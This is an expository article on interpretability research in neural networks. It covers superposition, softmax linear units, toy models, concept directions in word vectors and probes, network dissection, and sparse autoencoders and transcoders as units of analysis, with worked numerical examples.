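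Some arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 neurons have written to it by the middle of the model. At most 1,000 write vectors can be at right angles to one another, but random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles. The squared cosine between two of them averages 1/1,000, so a typical cosine is about 0.03. Now suppose a later neuron reads along the write vector of one early neuron, and every active neuron writes with strength 1. If 100 other neurons are active, their overlaps add up to noise of about $\sqrt{100/1000} \approx 0.3$, against a signal of 1. If all 100,000 are active, the noise is about 10, or ten times the signal. Real write vectors aren't random, but the example shows why reading one neuron's output this way depends on few neurons being active at once.

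Multiplying weights through the stream doesn't remove the overlaps. Two unrelated neurons will usually have a small virtual weight between them, only because so many vectors share the space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this kind of interference a central issue for explaining a model in general and not only its behavior on a particular example.

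### Softmax linear units

One response to unreadable neurons was to change the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's activation function with one that penalizes features for spreading over several neurons. GELU is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, which treats each entry separately. They swapped the sigmoid for a softmax over the layer's entries:

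$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

SoLU makes the neurons compete. If a feature produces a vector of length 4 and has a neuron to itself, the vector is $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and SoLU returns about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$. If the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, the vector is $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ and SoLU returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 1.

On its own, switching to the SoLU activation function made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed this performance loss. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

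Some of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each matching ordinary model, at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages that activated it strongly and took one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons met this standard, against about 35 percent of ordinary ones. At 64 layers the figures were 42 and 33 percent, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored roughly halfway between its SoLU and ordinary counterparts, so the activation function can't explain the whole difference.

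The SoLU models let the team interpret layers they couldn't interpret before, including the first MLP layer. They found separate neurons in early layers for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron in a middle layer that responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

The LayerNorm after SoLU restored performance, but it may also have restored the spread-out features. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector to a quarter of its size, LayerNorm scales it back up. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore still get through, unless a feature with its own neuron is active at the same time and dominates the result. The judges had looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where such features are tiny. One author sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more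 common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, though the authors thought the effect was too striking to be an artifact. They suspected that many features essential to performance had become harder to study than in an ordinary model, and warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss them entirely.

Elhage and colleagues also took the changes in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm let them through again, as one would expect if the model needed more features than it had neurons. That inference is reasonable, but they had originally added the LayerNorm to help with optimization, and better optimization may explain part of the recovery.

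The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's strongest activations only show whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active, and further experiments suggested that they may be a poor guide to its weaker activations. The 35 percent for ordinary models is therefore the share of neurons that look interpretable when strongly active.

### Features as directions in a toy model

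*Toy Models of Superposition* appeared less than three months after the SoLU paper. Instead of trying to prevent superposition, Elhage and colleagues asked when a network would use it. They call a representation linear if the activation vector is a sum

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A neuron in the next layer can then respond to a feature by means of a single dot product.

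Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they made up data in which the features were known. Each input is a list of $n$ features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

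$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\, (x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let both features have importance 1 and be active with probability $p = 1 - S$. The network could keep the first feature and always output the average for the second, with an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. It could also give them opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and $W^{\top}h = (0.8, -0.8)$. ReLU sets the negative number to zero, so both outputs are correct. If the features are $(0.8, 0.5)$, they partly cancel, and the output is $(0.3, 0)$. Errors occur only when both features are active, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

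If each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.003 and dropping a feature gives 0.031. If both are always active, sharing gives 0.33 and dropping one gives 0.08. Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever the probability $p$ that each feature is active is below 4/7. Without the ReLU, the output of $-0.8$ would count as an error every time, and superposition never lowers the loss in a purely linear network.

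Larger versions behave in much the same way. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a network trained on dense data (where every feature is always active) represents the five most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. As sparsity increases, networks begin to store extra features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones, and eventually put all the features in superposition. At 90 percent sparsity, the directions of five features in two dimensions form a pentagon.

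In these networks, nothing nonlinear acts on $h$. Replacing $W$ with $OW$ for any rotation $O$ leaves the output unchanged, because $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$. Like the residual stream, the hidden layer therefore has arbitrary axes, and superposition still occurs in it.

To see what a privileged basis changes, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, so that $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss.

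| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, each with its own neuron |
| 20 to 50% | Three features with their own neurons; three more share two neurons |
| 15% | Two features with their own neurons; five more share three neurons |
| 12% | One feature with its own neuron; six more share four neurons |
| 5 to 8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
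| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, one for each feature. The features line up with single neurons or small sets of them, so the axes matter here, whereas nothing favored that alignment in the version that could rotate. But the ReLU doesn't prevent superposition, and once features are rare enough, every neuron is polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this version. Restoring a list of numbers doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and training produces a network that uses it as little as possible. They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Here the ReLU is useful, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. This takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. When features were active at least 30 percent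 of the time, each neuron represented a single feature. At 0.1 percent, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had one strong feature and several weak ones. Such a neuron would seem to represent a single feature if someone checked only its strongest activations, which is the problem with the SoLU measure.

The experiments show that training produces superposition when the data contain more features than the network has neurons and the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues built both conditions into the data, so the experiments can't show that real text meets them. Their argument that it does is informal but fairly persuasive. Language models can recall facts about people mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens, and there must be a great many facts that rare. The theory also fits earlier observations, such as that the image classifier InceptionV1 has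 more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Still, they thought it "very unclear" how much of what they found would generalize to real networks. Comments published with the paper add reasons for caution. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the conditions under which superposition appears depend a lot on the activation function. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer trained toy models in which each neuron had one meaning, in some cases apparently without hurting performance.

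### Two reasons for leaving neurons

By the end of 2022 there were two arguments against interpreting a transformer one coordinate at a time. They apply to different vectors, though people often treat them as one.

Rotation symmetry rules out the coordinates of the residual stream as units of analysis, however many features the model has. If a stream of 1,000 dimensions holds just ten features, all at right angles, there is no superposition, but in almost any choice of coordinates each feature is still spread over all 1,000. Superposition casts doubt on MLP neurons, which the symmetry argument doesn't rule out. If a layer has 4,000 neurons and represents 10,000 features, the features can't all have their own neurons, even though the ReLU or GELU makes the axes special.

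The two problems also need different remedies. In the stream with ten features, some rotation gives each feature its own axis, and one can look for it by finding a direction, removing it from the activations, and searching for the next. With superposition, no such rotation exists, and removing one feature's direction also removes part of the others. One needs more directions than there are dimensions. Both problems can occur together in the stream, and the SoLU paper predicts that the pressure towards superposition is even stronger there than in MLPs, because the stream has no privileged basis to counteract it.

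Polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and ten features whose directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though the layer has enough dimensions for all ten. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes this point in its discussion of neuroscience, where it notes that a code can use every neuron for every input and still have no more features than dimensions. The SoLU paper mentions two other possibilities. Features might be misaligned with the neurons by chance, or a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things might represent a single concept that people don't recognize. The activation function makes misalignment less likely, but training doesn't always align features with neurons.

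In February 2023 Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, added a note to it about later research. He called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's "biggest weakness" and recalled that the team had speculated that superposition was the cause. He cited work by Black and colleagues as significant evidence that typical MLP neurons are polysemantic; his team was relieved that others had found this too. He also listed alternatives to superposition, including a proposal by Black's group to study polytopes, regions of activation space, instead of directions.

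Going by this history, the rotation argument probably did less to turn researchers away from neurons than its prominence suggests. Researchers had looked for directions in word embeddings long before, and *Zoom In* had already defined features as directions. The 2021 argument left directions as the only good option in the residual stream, but it favored neurons in MLP layers. Researchers turned away from MLP neurons because they had trouble interpreting them, and superposition then offered an explanation.

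That explanation had much weaker support than the rotation argument. It relied on toy models and the performance of the SoLU models, and about a third of the neurons in ordinary models had passed the quick test. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed either building models without superposition, as the SoLU team had tried, or leaving the model unchanged and searching its activations for more directions than it has neurons. Researchers soon took up the second approach, called dictionary learning.

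## The view that concepts are directions, from word vectors to probes

Researchers were fitting directions to concepts years before anyone had a theory of the transformer. De Varda and colleagues trace the practice to word embeddings, the vectors that language models of the early 2010s learned for each word in their vocabulary. The method changed little over the following decade. Researchers picked a concept, collected labeled examples of it, and looked for a direction in the model's vectors that separated them. The method's successes are the best early evidence for treating concepts as directions, and they don't depend on the rotation argument.

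### Arithmetic with word vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. They noticed that the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between "car" and "cars". Number was a roughly constant offset, and so were relations such as male and female. To answer a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed

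$$y = x_b - x_a + x_c$$

and picked the word whose vector had the largest cosine with $y$.

Take some made-up vectors with two entries: man $(1, 2)$, woman $(3, 1)$, king $(4, 6)$ and queen $(6.2, 4.8)$. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the sum is

$$y = (3, 1) - (1, 2) + (4, 6) = (6, 5).$$

Its cosine is above 0.99 with queen and 0.96 with king, so the answer is queen. (The real method first scales every vector to length one.) Neither coordinate stands for gender here, since going from man to woman raises the first and lowers the second. Rotating all four vectors together would not change any cosine or the answer.

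The researchers wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". Their largest vectors, with 1,600 entries, gave the right word 39.6 percent of the time, while guessing would be right far less than 1 percent of the time. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, reached 16.5 percent at best. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives a well-known example in which the vector for Madrid minus Spain plus France is closer to the vector for Paris than to that of any other word.

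In the recurrent network, the word vectors feed into an elementwise sigmoid, which might have made particular axes special. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the hidden nonlinearity in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Their skip-gram model uses each word's vector to predict the words around it. With 640 entries per vector, it correctly answered 55 percent of questions about meaning, such as capital cities and family relations, and 59 percent of questions about grammar, with synonyms of the expected word counted as wrong. The vector arithmetic therefore worked whether or not the architecture favored particular axes.

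The scores make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the search skips the three words in the question. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, pointed out that without this rule the nearest word is often the third word of the question. Suppose queen were at $(8, 3)$ in the example above. Its cosine with $y$ would be 0.94, below king's 0.96, but the method would still answer "queen" because it isn't allowed to answer "king". The method can therefore answer correctly even when the offsets are not close to parallel.

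### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a direction for gender that didn't depend on one pair of words. They used word vectors with 300 entries each, trained on Google News, and subtracted one vector from the other in ten pairs such as she and he, mother and father, and Mary and John. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because some words have other meanings. "Grandfather", for example, is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. So they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction, which they called $g$, explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than the first direction would for ten random vectors.

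The positions of occupations along the axis from "he" to "she" correlated at 0.51 with how strongly crowd workers associated each occupation with one gender. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end.

To remove the bias, they subtracted each neutral word's component along $g$ and scaled the result back to length one:

$$w \;\to\; \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}.$$

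Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. A second step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally far from every neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the embedding's top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotypes before the change, and 6 percent afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Removing one direction out of 300 had these effects while barely changing scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

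Three years later, in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that much of the bias remained. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used a clustering algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy, down from 98 percent. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

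They found the same problem in a second set of embeddings, which had been trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users could drop it. Clustering recovered the bias for 85.6 percent of words there.

This is a problem for the idea that gender *is* one direction, but less of a problem for directions in general. K-means, the algorithm they used, assigns each vector to the nearer of two centers, so the boundary between the groups is flat. The line between the centers is a direction that separates the words, and it is at right angles to $g$ because the debiased words have no component along $g$. The embedding apparently stored stereotypes along several directions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the most obvious one.

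### Probes and concept vectors

Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector. To study the layers of a deep network, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate small classifier on each layer's activations $h$:

$$\text{softmax}(W h + b).$$

Training the probe does not change the network. Each row of $W$ belongs to one class, whose score is the dot product of that row with the activations, plus a constant. Training a linear probe therefore means searching for one direction per class. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent on the input pixels to 31 percent after the last block.

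Later layers can't contain more information about the image than the pixels do, since the network computes them from the pixels. The falling error measures how easily a linear function can extract that information. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how steadily separability increased through the earlier layers too.

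Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used probes for concepts that the network had no label for. To study stripes, one collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations at some layer. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the *concept activation vector*. In one case, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

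They then asked whether the network's output depended on the concept. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at layer $l$ for an image $x$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that the remaining layers compute from them to get the logit of class $k$, and let $v$ be the concept vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along $v$. If the gradient of the zebra logit is $(3, -1)$ and the stripes vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$, so a little more "stripes" makes "zebra" more likely. The score for a concept is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

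A classifier will produce some vector even for a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from one half. Using this test, they rejected the result from one layer where "dotted" had seemed important for zebras.

To check the method against a known answer, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The share of wrong captions differed between the training sets. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on pictures without captions. The concept scores closely matched this measure. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers, their reliance on it depended on how often the captions had been wrong. Fifty people who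 looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for a prediction, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 percent of the time.

### Syntax trees in BERT

The methods so far look for one direction per concept. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole parse tree of a sentence. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the tree links "chef" directly to "was", while "store", the word just before "was", is four links away from it.

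Their probe is a matrix $B$ that maps each word's activation vector $h_i$ into another space. They trained $B$ so that squared distances in the new space would match the number of links $d_T$ between two words in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_T(i, j).$$

Squared distances suit a tree well. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras two words four links apart have a squared distance of 4.

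They tested the probe on newspaper sentences with parse trees annotated by people, and reconstructed each tree by joining the closest words. For layer 15 of BERT-large, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, this recovered 82.5 percent of the links. Joining each word to the next one recovered 48.9 percent, and the same probe on vectors from a recurrent layer with random weights recovered 59.8 percent. BERT-large's activation vectors have 1,024 entries, but the probe's accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 or 128 rows. The syntax that the probe captures therefore takes up a small subspace of the activations, and the method doesn't require that subspace to line up with any coordinates.

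### Comparing neurons with other directions

A probe can show that a good direction exists, but not whether neurons would have done as well. Two studies of vision networks compared neurons with random directions and reached opposite conclusions.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most activated individual neurons in the higher layers with those that most activated random combinations of neurons. The two sets seemed equally coherent to them, and they concluded that the space as a whole, rather than individual neurons, carries the meaning.

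Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this claim more systematically in *Network Dissection*. They used a large collection of images in which people had labeled the regions showing particular objects, textures and other concepts. For each unit, they compared the regions where it was strongly active with the labeled regions, and counted how many different concepts matched at least one unit. Then they rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and counted again. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same, so a change in the count can only come from the choice of axes. The count fell as the rotation increased, whereas it should have stayed about the same if meaning belonged to the space as a whole. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in two AlexNets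 trained on different image collections.

The two measures could disagree even on the same network. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars, each with activations of up to 10, and consider the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The best dog pictures score 8 along it and the best car pictures score 6. Someone who looks only at the top few images sees only dogs and concludes that the direction is as meaningful as a neuron. A test that compares all the strongly active regions with labels for "dog" also finds cars, so the match is worse. Judging by the top images misses the cars, a weakness the SoLU team later found in their own measure. People are also good at finding a common theme in a few similar pictures, whereas Bau and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance.

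For that reason, the rotation test seems the more reliable of the two. But it only shows that neurons beat *random* directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, whether a neuron's or a concept's. The stripes vector of Kim and colleagues could therefore be a better unit than any neuron without changing the test's result.

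AlexNet also applies ReLU to each of these units. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation did no harm in networks without a ReLU at the layer in question, but that those networks had far fewer units matching a concept even before rotation. For a transformer, the drop in AlexNet is a reason to take MLP neurons seriously, but it doesn't carry over to residual coordinates.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

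The main objection to probes is that their success may reveal nothing about how the model works. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through a network's random layers, before any training, cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. Hewitt made the same point about his own method in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, where he said that extracting a property from the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model learned that property.

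One worry is that the probe itself learns the task. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" was always, say, number 17. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels, much of its accuracy on parts of speech could come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, which is one reason to prefer probes that look for directions.

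A selective probe can still pick up the wrong property. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested two syntactic probes on grammatical but nonsensical sentences, where word meanings gave no help with the grammar. One probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. Some of what had looked like syntax was probably information about which words tend to go together.

Control tasks also do not show that the rest of the model uses the information. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity formula measures the effect of very small changes. A stronger test removes the property by subtracting the component along the probe's direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender, and then runs the remaining layers to see whether the model's behavior changes. The experiment on "plural" in Pythia-1B, where only one direction in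 an attention head affected the choice of verb, was a test of this kind.

Removing a direction can also give misleading results. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the property, or it may read it from another direction that the experimenter missed, which Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest could easily happen. If the output does change, the removed direction may also have carried something else that correlates with the property. Even so, removal is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone, particularly when removing other directions has no effect. Researchers working on current models have since also added directions to the activations to steer behavior.

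### What the rotation argument added

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the largest of several lines of research on BERT's internal representations probably applied probes to what they would call its residual stream. They distinguished their own approach from such "top-down" probing, in which the researcher decides beforehand what to look for. They also chose not to investigate the stream directly.

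Their argument nevertheless gave probing a justification. Until then, researchers fitted directions to the stream because doing so worked, and someone could reasonably have asked whether single coordinates would work just as well. If the stream is rotated, a linear probe's direction rotates with it and its accuracy stays the same, but the accuracy of the best single coordinate generally changes. Every coordinate axis is also a direction, so the best coordinate can never beat the best direction, and the architecture gives no reason to expect it to come close. Some properties, like BERT's parse trees, may need a set of directions rather than one.

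The argument didn't provide a way to find the directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed pairs of gendered words, Kim and colleagues needed pictures of stripes, and Hewitt and Manning needed a large collection of annotated sentences. Nobody can collect such examples for a concept they haven't thought of, which seriously limits anyone who wants to know everything a model represents.

Principal component analysis needs no labels, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites the success of methods like it as one reason to favor directions over neurons. But the method returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, all at right angles to one another, so it can't recover features in superposition. In the toy model that stored five equally common features as a pentagon in two dimensions, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the method would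 return two arbitrary perpendicular axes, at most one of which could line up with a feature.

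## The view that learned dictionaries supply the units

Dictionary learning is meant to find directions without labeled examples. Its advocates reason that if features are directions, outnumber the dimensions, and are each rarely active, then researchers can learn the directions from the activations alone. They look for a large set of vectors such that every activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. This set is called a *dictionary*, and on this view its entries, the *dictionary latents*, are the units for describing a model.

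### How sparsity picks out directions

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, computed the latents' activations $f$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ as

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each row of $W_e$ is a latent's read vector, and the unit vector $d_i$ is its write vector. Training minimizes

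$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes activity. The write vectors need a fixed length, or the SAE could reduce the penalty just by making them longer and the activations smaller.

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

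When only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is $(-1, 1.73)$. Its dot products with the three directions are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$, and ReLU turns these into $(0, 2, 0)$, which is correct. But the three directions sum to zero, so $(1, 3, 1)$ would rebuild the vector equally well. Training favors $(0, 2, 0)$ because its penalty is $2\alpha$, compared with $5\alpha$ for $(1, 3, 1)$.

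The penalty also determines the directions. A dictionary with all its directions rotated by 30 degrees can still rebuild every vector without error, but it needs two latents, with strengths of 2.31 and 1.15, to represent a vector of length 2 along one of the true directions. This raises the penalty from $2\alpha$ to $3.46\alpha$. So if only one feature is active at a time, training favors the directions that the model used. When two are active, their strengths are harder to recover. For $d_1 + 2d_2$, the same dot products and ReLU give $(0, 1.5, 0)$ instead of $(1, 2, 0)$.

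Researchers had hoped that the elementwise nonlinearity in an MLP would push each feature onto its own axis. In an SAE, the sparsity penalty pushes features onto the dictionary's axes instead. For example, rotating the latent activations $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has the same length but a penalty 1.41 times as large. Rotating the model's activations and the dictionary together leaves the active latents and the loss unchanged, so the method suits a space like the residual stream, where the architecture favors no axes. But an SAE will produce axes for any data, so showing that they correspond to anything in the model requires separate evidence.

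The penalty also shrinks activations. In the one-feature case with $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is 1.75 instead of 2, because lowering the activation to 1.75 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Later designs impose sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

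### Dictionaries for MLP activations

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic turned to dictionaries after giving up on training models to have readable neurons, the approach behind SoLU. They had even trained models in which only one neuron per layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss on next-token prediction. For example, suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

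"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Attention-only models could already be analyzed by multiplying out their weights, so the MLP activations were the part that still had to be decomposed. Using the MLP also allowed the learned latents to be compared with neurons. The paper's SAEs were trained on 8 billion activation vectors and had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Its analysis concentrated on one dictionary of 4,096 latents.

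One latent in the dictionary responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 percent of those where its activation is above 5. Subtracting the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The latent's write vector has sizable entries for at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the layer one neuron at a time would have missed it.

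They chose that example because it was easy to check. For a broader comparison, one author scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote descriptions of latents and neurons and used them to pick out the tokens that each made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, with 50 percent expected by chance.

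The second test is more informative. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. But if a latent's description also predicts what the model does with the activations afterwards, it must reflect something about the model. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents were for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

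Finally, they compared two transformers trained from different random seeds. The activity of a typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model's dictionary, against 0.46 for neurons. Each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512, which may explain part of the difference. They remained agnostic about whether models are really composed of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. Still, they took the matches as a sign that the features exist in some sense beyond a single model.

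### Dictionaries for the residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied two Pythia models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 entries. They saw little reason to expect features to line up with the stream's coordinates but included the coordinates as a baseline, along with random directions, principal components and *independent component analysis* (ICA), an older method that looks for statistically independent directions.

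A language model wrote a description of each direction from text that activated it, then used the description to predict the direction's activations on other text. The direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In the early layers, the dictionary latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the baselines. The language model was given only the text, not the direction's effect on the output, which may matter more in late layers. Scores also varied a lot between latents. The scores of the first five latents in one dictionary ranged from $-0.11$, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for the number 5 and, more weakly, some names.

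Their test of causal effects used sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be "Bob". They ran the same sentence with another name in place of Bob, copied latents' activations from that run into the original, and counted how many they had to copy before the model predicted the other name. Changing the prediction took fewer latents than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity rather than from having more vectors.

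In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to 34 million latents for the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. By then most researchers were training dictionaries on vectors for which the architecture defines no alternative units, such as neurons.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a vector, but not how the model computed it. To get from one layer's latents to the next layer's, one still has to go through the MLP and its neurons. A *transcoder* replaces the MLP instead. It takes the layer's input $x$ and learns to produce the layer's output $m(x)$:

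$$\hat{m}(x) = b + \sum_i \text{ReLU}(r_i \cdot x + c_i)\, w_i.$$

A transcoder is itself an MLP, with a read vector $r_i$ and a write vector $w_i$ for each latent, but it is much wider than the layer it approximates, and training keeps most of its latents inactive. The virtual weight from an early latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ is the dot product $r_j \cdot w_i$. Transcoders therefore restore the method of multiplying weights through the residual stream, which MLP layers had blocked in 2021, with latents in place of neurons.

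If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, each layer's transcoder needs its own latent for it. A *cross-layer transcoder* needs only one, because each of its latents reads from the stream at one layer and has a separate write vector for that layer's MLP output and every later one:

$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = b^{(l)} + \sum_{k \le l}\, \sum_i f_i^{(k)}\, w_i^{(k \to l)}.$$

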